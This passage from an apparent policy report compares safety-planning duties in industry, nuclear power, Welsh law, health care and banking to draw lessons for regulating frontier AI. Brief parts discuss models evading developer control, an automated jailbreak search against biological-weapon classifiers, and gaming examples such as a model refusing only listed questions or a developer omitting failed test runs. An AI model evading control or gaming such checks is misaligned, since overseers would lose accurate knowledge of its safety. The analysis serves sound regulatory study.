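Bennear also doubts that a written plan changes decisions on a rig. Imagine a crew that can save $100,000 by skipping a test. The chance that this starts an accident is 1 in 10,000, and the crew believes there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the other safeguards will fail to stop it. If a disaster would cost the company $20 billion, the expected cost of the shortcut is

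1/10,000 × 1/100 × $20 billion = $20,000,

so the shortcut looks worthwhile. But if the crews responsible for the other safeguards reason in the same way, those safeguards might fail 1 time in 10. The expected cost is then $200,000, and the shortcut is a bad bet. A safety plan might correct the mistake by changing the company's culture. It might also gather dust, or reassure each crew that somebody else is being careful.

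Some critics reject this approach altogether. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US advocacy group, regards safety cases as self-regulation and thought it extremely unfortunate that the commission endorsed them when it could have set a higher standard. The record does not settle that dispute, because strict, detailed rules were in force when Deepwater Horizon exploded.

### The Welsh future generations law

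The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 contains the whole cycle and applies to organisations without shareholders. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that the law sets seven broad goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. It covers 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and the national museum. Each body must set its own objectives to contribute as much as it can to the goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.

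This duty requires more of councils than California requires of AI developers. If a council decides that no child in its area should live in a cold home, it must publish a statement explaining why this objective serves the national goals, what steps it will take and when it expects to succeed. The statement must also cover how the council will manage the work, fund it each year and keep the steps under review. In choosing its objective and steps, the council must consider five "ways of working": thinking long term, preventing problems, checking for effects on other objectives, collaborating, and involving the people concerned. Every year it must report its progress, review the objective and publish any change.

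Ministers measure national progress with 50 indicators and set future milestones for some of them. The Auditor General examines how public bodies set and pursue their objectives. A Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, advises the bodies, monitors them and can formally review them. Bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, but the Act lets them decline for a good reason or choose another course.

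Measured well-being in Wales has hardly changed after ten years of the Act. Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* draws on a January 2026 workshop with people who had worked under the Act, evidence given to an inquiry by the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), and Carnegie UK's index of life in the UK. That index has been flat in Wales since it began. Social well-being in Wales is above the UK average, but economic well-being is no better and democratic well-being is notably lower. Official surveys of personal well-being also show little change since the Act.

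These figures are a poor test of the law. Carnegie UK's index covers only three years, all after the Act, so it can't be used to compare well-being before and after. National well-being also depends on wages, prices and decisions made in London. The council in the example could insulate every home it owns and still have more children living in the cold after energy prices rise. Even if well-being stayed flat, the law might have prevented a fall.

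Evidence about decisions is more direct but disputed. People credit the Act with influencing the Welsh Government's decisions to cancel a motorway relief road and change the school curriculum. Official documents also drew on the Act in proposing a 20 mph speed limit on residential streets and extending free school meals to all primary pupils. Carnegie UK found little agreement on whether ministers would have made the same choices without it. Calvin Jones, an academic who gave evidence to the Senedd inquiry in 2025, called the Act an "excuse for good people to do the right thing". If he is right, the Act strengthens the position of officials who already wanted to act but has little effect on the others.

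Workshop participants blamed funding and institutions as much as the law. One complaint was that the Welsh Act had been "plonked on top" of a public sector with little to spend and no incentive to follow it. Public bodies with annual budgets struggle to pay for prevention that takes ten years to show results. New Zealand instead requires its government to include well-being objectives in each budget and explain the long-term effects of its budget decisions. Some participants also found the Welsh goals too abstract to guide daily work.

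Critics call the Act unenforceable partly because of a 2019 case in which residents of Neath Port Talbot tried to use it to stop the closure of a local school. A High Court judge held that judicial review was not appropriate and described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Sophie Howe, the Commissioner at the time, replied that the case was at a very early stage and set no precedent. Stokes and Smyth, legal scholars quoted by Carnegie UK, argue that parts of the Act, such as the duty to set objectives, are ordinary obligations that courts can enforce. The two positions are compatible, because a court could order a council to publish the objectives the Act requires but be unwilling to decide whether they are good enough.

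The Commissioner's strongest power is the formal review, but the office carried out only two in the Act's first decade, on public purchasing in 2021 and on the Welsh Government in 2022. The reviewed bodies accepted the recommendations, and the current Commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Senedd inquiry that the office would carry out a review every six months if it had the resources. Others fear that tougher enforcement would produce box-ticking. One workshop participant cited the Equality Act as a warning because it has strong legal powers but has not changed how officials make decisions.

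### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Judging from these cases, a planning duty is more likely to help when failures are frequent enough to learn from, the technology is stable enough for a plan to remain valid, the regulator can judge the plan, and the organisation itself benefits from much of what the public needs. These are inferences from a few imperfect studies. A duty may still be worth having where some of these conditions are not met, particularly if the alternatives would fail too.

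The chemical plants and the oil rigs differ in the feedback they get. Within a year, a factory manager and the state can both see whether a redesigned process has reduced releases. AI developers get plenty of similar feedback about small failures, such as when users find ways around safeguards, models misbehave in tests, or intruders probe company networks. But developers cannot learn by trial and error from the mass-casualty events that the state laws are meant to prevent.

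Data on near misses could partly fill the gap. The US offshore regulator has enlisted the federal transport statistics bureau to run a confidential system for reporting them, and the National Academies committee hopes the data will show which smaller events lead towards catastrophe. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require could serve the same purpose for AI. These reports will help only if the failures they cover share causes with the disasters, since a developer could halve the number of users who trick its model into swearing without making a biological attack any less likely.

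The condition of stable technology needs more care. Coglianese and Lazer are right that rapid change is a reason to choose planning duties over fixed rules, but it also makes plans go out of date. In 2002, officials at the US Department of Agriculture's two largest meat inspection offices said that reviewing all the plants' food safety plans could take up to five more years. A plant that changed its process could therefore operate for years on a plan that nobody in government had assessed.

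Frontier AI clearly fails this condition because it changes much faster than meat packing. OpenAI's release of o1, for example, made any safety plan that tracked danger only through training computation incomplete. But rapid change counts less against planning duties than against rules that prescribe specific measures, since a developer can rewrite its plan sooner than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

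A capable regulator seems to matter in every field. US Department of Agriculture inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they weren't trained to assess the design of a plant's plan, so they could judge only whether the plant followed it. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the duty began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

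Staffing differs just as much offshore. The British and Norwegian regulators employ relatively large expert workforces to oversee fewer than 500 facilities between them. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors, most of them used to working from checklists, for more than 2,000 facilities. The US pipeline regulator has struggled to hire and keep people who can judge a safety programme, partly because private companies pay better.

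There are so few frontier developers that even a small office could study each one closely. But the same companies compete for the people that office would need, and they can usually pay more than a government can. Audits can also be too slow. Canada's energy regulator can take nearly a year to audit one pipeline operator's management systems, and in that time an AI developer may have replaced the model being audited. No US state has yet built a regulator like the one Britain has for oil platforms. The EU's AI Office receives the necessary documents, but it is not yet clear whether it can judge them well.

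The last condition, aligned interests, holds for some AI risks but not others. A developer has a strong interest in stopping thieves from taking its model weights, because they are among its most valuable property. It has a weaker interest in delaying a profitable model over a small chance of catastrophe. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would pay only 5% of the cost even if the courts took everything it owned. The National Academies committee notes that insurance, bankruptcy and short terms of office can all lead managers to discount such losses, and that US law at the time of Deepwater Horizon capped an operator's liability for spill damages at $75 million.

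Competition widens the gap, since a developer that delays bears the loss while its rivals share the benefit. The broken safety commitments that ARI complains of are what one would expect under those incentives. Firms with weak incentives also try to avoid a duty altogether. The National Academies committee describes a study in which some small chemical firms moved hazardous stock off site to get below the legal threshold, and in some cases stored it less safely than before. An AI developer could similarly keep a dangerous model just under 10^26 operations.

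Wales helps show how much aligned interests can achieve alone. Its public bodies exist to serve the people the Act protects, and they mostly support the Act's principles. But results have been hard to find, because the bodies lacked money, the overseers lacked staff, and the goals were too remote from anything a single body controlled.

### Matching the duty to each risk

A legislator can use different forms of rule for different parts of AI. The National Academies committee found that regulators usually divide a problem into parts. To stop steel pipelines from corroding, US and Canadian regulators prescribe a proven electrical treatment. To stop pipes from bursting, the US regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the operator choose the steel. The risk of damage by farmers and builders varies by place, so each operator must write its own prevention programme, as well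 as joining a hotline that people call before they dig.

The table applies the same approach to four risks covered by the AI laws. The judgments are rough and could change as safeguards improve.

| Risk | Feedback from failures | Developer's own incentive | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Some: attempted break-ins are common, but a skilled theft may go unnoticed | Strong | Prescribed minimum security, with a plan for more capable attackers |
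| Help with cyberattacks | Fairly frequent, though investigators may not be able to trace an attack to a model | Moderate | A plan, revised as incident reports come in |
| Help with biological weapons | Almost none outside tests | Weak if safeguards delay or limit a product | A plan that the regulator judges before release |
| A model evading its developer's control | Frequent in tests, but test behaviour may be unrepresentative | Mixed: developers want reliable models but also want them soon | A plan that the regulator judges before the developer uses the model widely, including internally |

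The duty is easiest to justify for cyberattacks, because a developer that plans badly will find out fairly soon and can correct itself. It is much less certain to work for biological weapons and loss of control. Fixed rules would be no better, since nobody yet knows a complete set of safeguards to prescribe, and a rule based on outcomes could apply only after a disaster.

A legislature can change the regulator's ability more directly than the other three conditions, by paying for staff and giving them access. That ability matters most for the risks in the last two rows. A poor pollution plan will eventually show up in a factory's emissions, but if a developer's plan for preventing biological weapons misuse is poor, the regulator's review may be the last chance to find out before someone uses the model to cause harm.

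## Writing the safety objective

To judge a developer's plan, a regulator needs a statement of how safe the result must be. Whoever drafts the duty must decide what that statement describes, how strict it is, and whether the legislature, the regulator or the developer writes it. The laws now in force leave most of these decisions to developers. Regulators of factories and nuclear reactors have made the same decisions publicly and expressed them in figures.

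### Harm, capability or safeguards

An objective can describe the harm to prevent, what the model can do, or the state of the safeguards. The table gives example wording for biological weapons.

| What it describes | Possible wording | What a regulator can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The yearly chance that someone uses the developer's models to kill more than 50 people stays below 1 in 10,000 | The argument and the evidence behind it | Nobody can observe the chance directly |
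| Capability | The developer releases no model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, unless it has added extra safeguards | Results of tests on the model | It leaves out how many people will try and what else might stop them |
| Safeguards | Skilled testers with 500 hours cannot get the model to answer a fixed list of dangerous questions | Results of tests on the safeguards | It leaves out other routes to the same harm, such as theft of the weights |

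A harm objective is closest to what the public cares about, but capability thresholds are more common in AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists them in nine of the twelve developers' frameworks it compares. Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model against them before release without guessing how many terrorists will try to use it.

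A threshold that leaves the terrorists out also misses differences in who can use a model. Two models with equal knowledge of pathogens fall on the same side of the threshold even if one is open to 200 vetted laboratories and the other to a billion people. The second is far more dangerous. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list this among the field's unsolved problems. They add that developers find it harder to justify how strong safeguards should be when a threshold has no link to a particular way of causing harm.

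Many thresholds also need a baseline, because they measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these are safer than a rival's latest model, which some developers use. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, and everyone treats that increase as negligible, after 20 releases the risk is 1.05^20 ≈ 2.7 times what it was.

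The risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice also start from capability, though the clause that METR reproduces lets developers add estimates of risk or of the model's propensities (what it tends to do). Each developer then writes its own test of acceptable risk. In a developer's own framework, crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards, which the developer judges against a separate standard. OpenAI's standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Neither standard sets a maximum probability, and neither does the Code. Capability can be measured, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on how the developer interprets words such as "sufficiently" and "strong".

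### Limits for factories and reactors

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, an approach it first developed for nuclear power stations. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it periodically.

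Under ALARP, a company must adopt a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cut a developer's yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected benefit is

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $10 trillion = $500 million a year.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require a safeguard only if it cost less than the value of the harm it prevented. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test would require it even if it cost somewhat more. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not rely on costs and benefits alone, partly because comparing them sets no upper bound on risk. The FRONTIER Act's standard, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, also sets no upper bound.

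Limits on individual risk don't account for disasters that could devastate a town while adding little to any one resident's yearly chance of death. HSE therefore has a separate guideline for a single major industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE then turned this political decision about one place into a general criterion.

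HSE says the limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate among construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show, and in its experience that is usually enough. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, so a numerical limit might matter more for them than for builders.

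American nuclear regulators took longer to settle on figures. In 1954 Congress required reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public but did not define the term, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a commercial reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes what followed in its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that it consider numerical goals. The committee's 1980 trial version set two numbers for each kind of risk, a limit that a plant must not exceed and a lower goal to aim for. The history calls choosing these criteria a predominantly social and political task.

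The committee based one limit and goal on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, equal to the low end of the coal estimate, with a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC's final goals, from 1986, set limits relative to everyday dangers instead. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that an average person near the plant already faces. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents should kill no more than 5 in every 10 million. Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to cancer deaths from other causes among people in the area. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The goals were a policy statement, not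 a regulation, but according to the NRC they influenced later decisions, including how it analysed proposed changes to existing plants.

These risks are too small to confirm by counting deaths near a plant, so engineers use stand-ins, such as the calculated frequency of a large early release of radioactive material, which should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports significant margins between the stand-ins and the health goals, so a plant that just meets the stand-ins probably does better than the goals require.

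An AI law could copy this arrangement by stating a limit on harm and having the regulator derive stricter thresholds for capability and safeguards from it. Nuclear engineers can estimate how many people a given release of radiation would harm, but no one has a comparably tested way to estimate deaths from a model's score on a biology exam, so the thresholds would be hard to derive.

The drafter also has to decide how precisely to define the required level of safety. Under a fixed limit, a company knows when it may stop reducing risk. A duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires it to keep looking for reasonable improvements, but makes it harder to know what compliance requires. In July, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed replacing the similar American principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", in its radiation protection rules.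 It would rely instead on existing dose limits and specified precautions, which it considers clearer and more objective.

The word "acceptable", as in the EU Code, is looser than either. It lets a regulator ask for more as knowledge improves, and it avoids false precision. But it gives an official little basis for rejecting a powerful company's assessment. HSE's approach, which combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below it, looks better suited to frontier AI, provided that everyone understands how hard it is for a developer to prove that its risk is below the ceiling.

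### A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a legislature required each frontier developer to keep its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at or below 1 in 10,000. Five developers working for ten years make 50 developer-years. If each is exactly at the limit and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.5%.

For a single company, this limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is twice as strict as HSE's guideline for an industrial site, and both apply to events that kill about 50 people or more. The total risk from all companies matters more to the public. Five developers at the limit would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, and a sixth would raise it further even if every company complied. To keep the whole industry's risk to 1 in 10,000, the legislature would have to limit each of the five to 1 in 50,000. Ziosi and colleagues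 list this kind of accumulation across companies as another open problem.

A single figure also sets the same limit for an attack that kills 60 people as for a pandemic that kills 5 million. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's guideline would permit a pandemic of that size only once in 500 million years. This is only an illustration, because HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam. But it suggests that an AI law needs separate limits for catastrophes of different sizes.

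The next problem is showing that a developer meets the limit. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of getting through n developer-years without a catastrophe would be 0.9999^n. For a clean record to show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower than that, this chance must fall to 5%:

0.9999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

Five developers would need about 6,000 years, and their models and safeguards would have to stay equally risky throughout. Ten years without an incident at any of the five would rule out, at the same confidence, only yearly risks above about 6%, nearly 600 times the limit.

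Compliance has to be judged almost entirely by the developer's self-assessment. The developer can estimate the risk of a catastrophe only by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each. It might put the chance that a capable group tries to build a biological weapon with its model at 1 in 10 each year, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards at 1 in 10, and the chance that the model's help then leads to mass deaths at 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. Testing can inform the estimate for the safeguards, but the other two depend mostly on judgement about attackers and laboratories. If the developer has underestimated each of the three by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times the limit, or about 1 in 370.

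Errors of this size have occurred in fields with better data. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, cites Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same owner and the same Westinghouse reactor design. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. Recalculation reduced the ratio to two.

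A regulator should therefore read "1 in 10,000" as the conclusion of an argument, not a measurement. The figure is still useful because the developer must set out its assumptions one by one to produce it, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest. The NRC's advisory committee took a similar view in 1979. It expected engineering judgement to be the main basis for many decisions, and thought numerical goals would give that judgement a yardstick.

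A numerical safety objective could, however, punish candour. A developer that honestly estimates its risk at 1 in 1,000 would break the law, while a careless rival that wrote 1 in 100,000 would appear to comply. Ziosi and colleagues ask how to write objectives that reduce perverse incentives like this one. Part of the answer is to legally require sound reasoning as well as a low enough estimate, so that an unsupported low estimate also counts as a breach.

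### Goals that Anthropic sets for itself

Anthropic has been trying the opposite approach, in which the developer writes its own objectives and publicly assesses its own progress. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) lists goals with target dates, reports whether it has met them and logs every change. Most of the goals concern the state of safeguards. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but it hopes that stating them publicly will make its departments cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

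One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company ran an automated system on eight questions against three generations of the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme had taken weeks or months.

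An outsider with access to the records could check this goal by repeating the scoring, because the goal is a specific comparison. But Anthropic also set itself the vaguer test of whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, and it judged the result itself. Finding more jailbreaks makes a model safer only if the company fixes them.

The main security goal is much harder to check. By 1 July 2027 Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements. If the list had 40 items, the goal does not specify whether 28 would be enough, or whether it would matter if the missing 12 were the ones most likely to stop a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it means only insiders can grade such a goal properly. Employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit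 Trust receive the full version. A regulator with confidential access could grade the goal more independently.

Some goals are easy to check but do little to measure safety. Anyone will be able to see whether Anthropic publishes its proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies by 15 December 2026, but publishing it will not make a model safer. Another goal could be completed without setting a new one. Anthropic promised an internal report on how long it should keep customers' data, followed by either a new goal or an announcement that it would not set one. It finished the report in March, announced in May that it would set no new goal, and marked the item as completed, though it said that a major project on data retention was under way.

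The alignment goal is a clearer example of what a voluntary system permits. It was due on 1 October 2026 and covered checks on whether Anthropic's model, Claude, follows its Constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should act. Anthropic reported that it had published alignment assessments but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It said it had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October it retired the goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas, though Anthropic still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date.

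Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the shortfall, which outsiders know about only from its own log. But a binding duty would have required it to keep the old objective in force until it had a replacement.

### Whether developers should choose

The best argument for letting developers choose their own objectives is that they know what is possible. A regulator would have struggled in February to specify the jailbreak comparison, and might have asked for something useless. Other developers can also adopt goals that one company sets for itself. Anthropic adopted ASL-3, a security and misuse standard, before knowing whether it could meet it. Anthropic now says the standard proved feasible, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted somewhat similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But a company that faced fines for missing its own targets would have good reason to set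 easy ones.

Critics reply that a developer is not much constrained by a standard if it both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the "strong argument" standard, because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Mowshowitz finds some good details in the Roadmap but little that would bind the company to do more than it already thinks right.

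Competition makes the problem worse. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is true, it is a reason to bind every developer to the same objective. Anthropic largely agrees, and would prefer that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate across the industry.

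ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator write the safety objective. Developers would contribute evidence, but the regulator would write minimum standards on a fixed cycle, and no new standard could offer less protection than the last. Each developer would still set its own thresholds in its framework, stated as model behaviour or test results, and the regulator would judge whether they met the minimum.

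A floor that can only rise would stop developers from quietly weakening their promises, but it would also give them a strong reason to lobby for a low one at the start. ARI would let technical requirements loosen as safety science advances, so long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink. To apply that rule, the regulator would have to estimate the margin, and would face the same problem as a developer claiming to meet 1 in 10,000.

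These arguments favour dividing the work between the legislature, the regulator and developers. Developers' technical knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how large a chance of mass death the public should accept, which is a political question. The legislature should name the harms and set a ceiling on the chance of each, as ministers in effect did for Canvey Island. The regulator can then turn those ceilings into minimum thresholds and safeguards, drawing on what developers know. Developers could still set stricter goals than these minimums, and if they missed one, they should have to explain why publicly but should not be fined.

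## Choosing measures and seeing how they are gamed

An accurate measure, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, can become misleading once a company's fines or launch dates depend on it, because the company then has a reason to influence the result.

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording overstates the problem a little. Many targets produce real improvements as well as gaming, and a legislator needs to know how much of each to expect.

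### How a target moves effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained part of the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, the worker may neglect the others without lying or breaking any rule.

Consider a safety team with ten units of effort. Each unit of measured work, such as blocking the prompts in a standard test, adds 3 to the team's score and cuts risk by 1. Each unit of unmeasured work, such as looking for attacks that the test leaves out, adds nothing to the score but cuts risk by 2. If the team spends m units on measured work, then

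score = 3m, and
risk cut = m + 2 × (10 − m) = 20 − m.

| Measured work | Unmeasured work | Score | Risk cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

If the team moves from an even split to measured work alone, its score rises from 15 to 30 while the protection falls from 15 to 10. A regulator who could see only the score would think safety had improved.

Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how strongly to reward the measured job when the other cannot be measured at all. The best reward is proportional to

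B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the example every unit displaces a full unit, so the result is 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, and any reward for the score does harm. If each unit displaced only a quarter of a unit, the result would be 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and some reward would be worthwhile. The best reward also shrinks as the measure gets noisier.

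A target can also increase the total amount of safety work. Suppose that without a target the team would spend only four units on safety, divided evenly, and cut risk by 2 + 4 = 6. A target that made it spend ten units, all on measured work, would cut risk by 10. That is more than 6, though only half of what ten well-chosen units could achieve. A distorting target may therefore be worth having for a developer that does little safety work, but harmful for one that already works hard on the right things.

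### Targets in English health care

England used strong targets in its National Health Service (NHS) in the 2000s. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or ambulances. Bevan and Hood call this "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

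The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. The government had first asked hospitals to deal with 90% of patients within four hours and then raised the figure to 98%, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. *New Zealand's emergency department target* reports that many commentators credit the four-hour target for the improvement, partly because Scotland and Wales had no such target and saw no comparable improvement.

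Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes how the four UK countries used this target with different timetables and measurement systems. Before the target counted towards the English star ratings, some trusts managed only about 40%. By the end of the first year in which it counted, even the worst reported about 70%.

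*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) looked at how trusts achieved figures like these. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering the building, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured their performance.

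Some trusts altered their recorded figures. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three.

Trusts also had much freedom to decide which calls counted. The share they classed as possibly life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A trust that reached 700 of 1,000 such calls in time would score 70% and miss the target. If it moved 100 of the late calls into a less urgent category, it would score 700 out of 900, or 78%, and pass without reaching anyone sooner.

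Bevan and Hood criticize the government for assuming that the part of health care it measured could stand for the whole, and that gaming did not matter. They do not conclude that the improvements were imaginary, but without systematic audits of the figures, nobody could tell how much of the reported success was real.

### Banks that rated their own loans

Hospitals at least reported events that had happened, whereas under some financial rules banks report their own estimates of future risk. A frontier developer would also report its own estimates if the law limited its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

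A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the standard approach in the Basel II rules, a typical loan of €100 million to a company without a credit rating requires €8 million of capital. Germany adopted these rules in 2007 and let banks with approved models calculate the requirement from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. If the model halved the loan's risk weight, the bank would need only €4 million of capital and could use the other €4 million to lend more.

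Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so they could compare loans made by the same bank under each approach. The banks' estimates for the new rules were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often and lost more money, yet banks held less capital against them. The banks with the most to gain from low estimates underreported risk the most, which is hard to explain as honest error.

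Banks also charged higher interest rates on loans made under the new rules, which is even stronger evidence because it suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. An AI regulator could look for similar contradictions, such as a developer reporting that a model is very unlikely to help with a cyberattack while its security team prepares for such attacks as if they were likely.

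Bank supervisors can check a bank's risk estimates against outcomes because loans default often. If a bank makes 10,000 loans with an estimated default rate of 1% a year, about 100 should default in a year. If 175 do, a supervisor has good reason to distrust the model, although a recession could also explain part of the gap. An AI regulator cannot check an estimate of catastrophic risk this way because catastrophes are too rare. German supervisors approved the banks' models and the estimates were still too low, so approval alone is unlikely to stop a developer from understating its risks.

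### Telling the forms of gaming apart

These cases involve different kinds of failure, and each leaves different evidence.

| Form | Health care example | Possible AI example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the target but missing the point | Ambulances reach more patients in just under eight minutes, while patients who used to wait 20 minutes still do | A model refuses every question on a known list but answers the same questions reworded | The measure improves, but a separate measure of the same objective does not |
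| Shifting effort | An eye hospital sees new patients sooner and delays follow-up appointments | A developer moves staff from preventing theft by insiders to stopping the outside attacks that testers try | The measure improves while related work that nobody measures gets worse |
| False reporting | An ambulance trust "corrects" its response times | A developer leaves failed test runs out of its results | The reported figure conflicts with the original records, or results cluster implausibly just inside the target |

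A cluster of recorded times just below a target may or may not mean that the records are false. Ambulance journey times vary smoothly with distance and traffic, so a cluster just below eight minutes is suspicious. A cluster of emergency patients leaving just before four hours may be genuine, because staff can see the clock and decide to move them. The records would then be accurate, but a patient who left at three hours and 55 minutes may have needed longer.

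The remedies differ too. When a company meets the target without achieving its purpose, the regulator needs a better measure. When effort shifts toward the measured work, the regulator can measure the neglected work as well or weaken the reward for the measured work. When a company reports falsely, someone with no interest in overlooking errors must check the original records.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

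In November 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about a measure that could slow the whole industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in a post for the company that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, or token, in a huge body of data. This stage is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before:

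loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's figures use a fixed set of code from its own software. If they use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99 ≈ 37%. At 0.76, the probability is about 47%. Researchers also express the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

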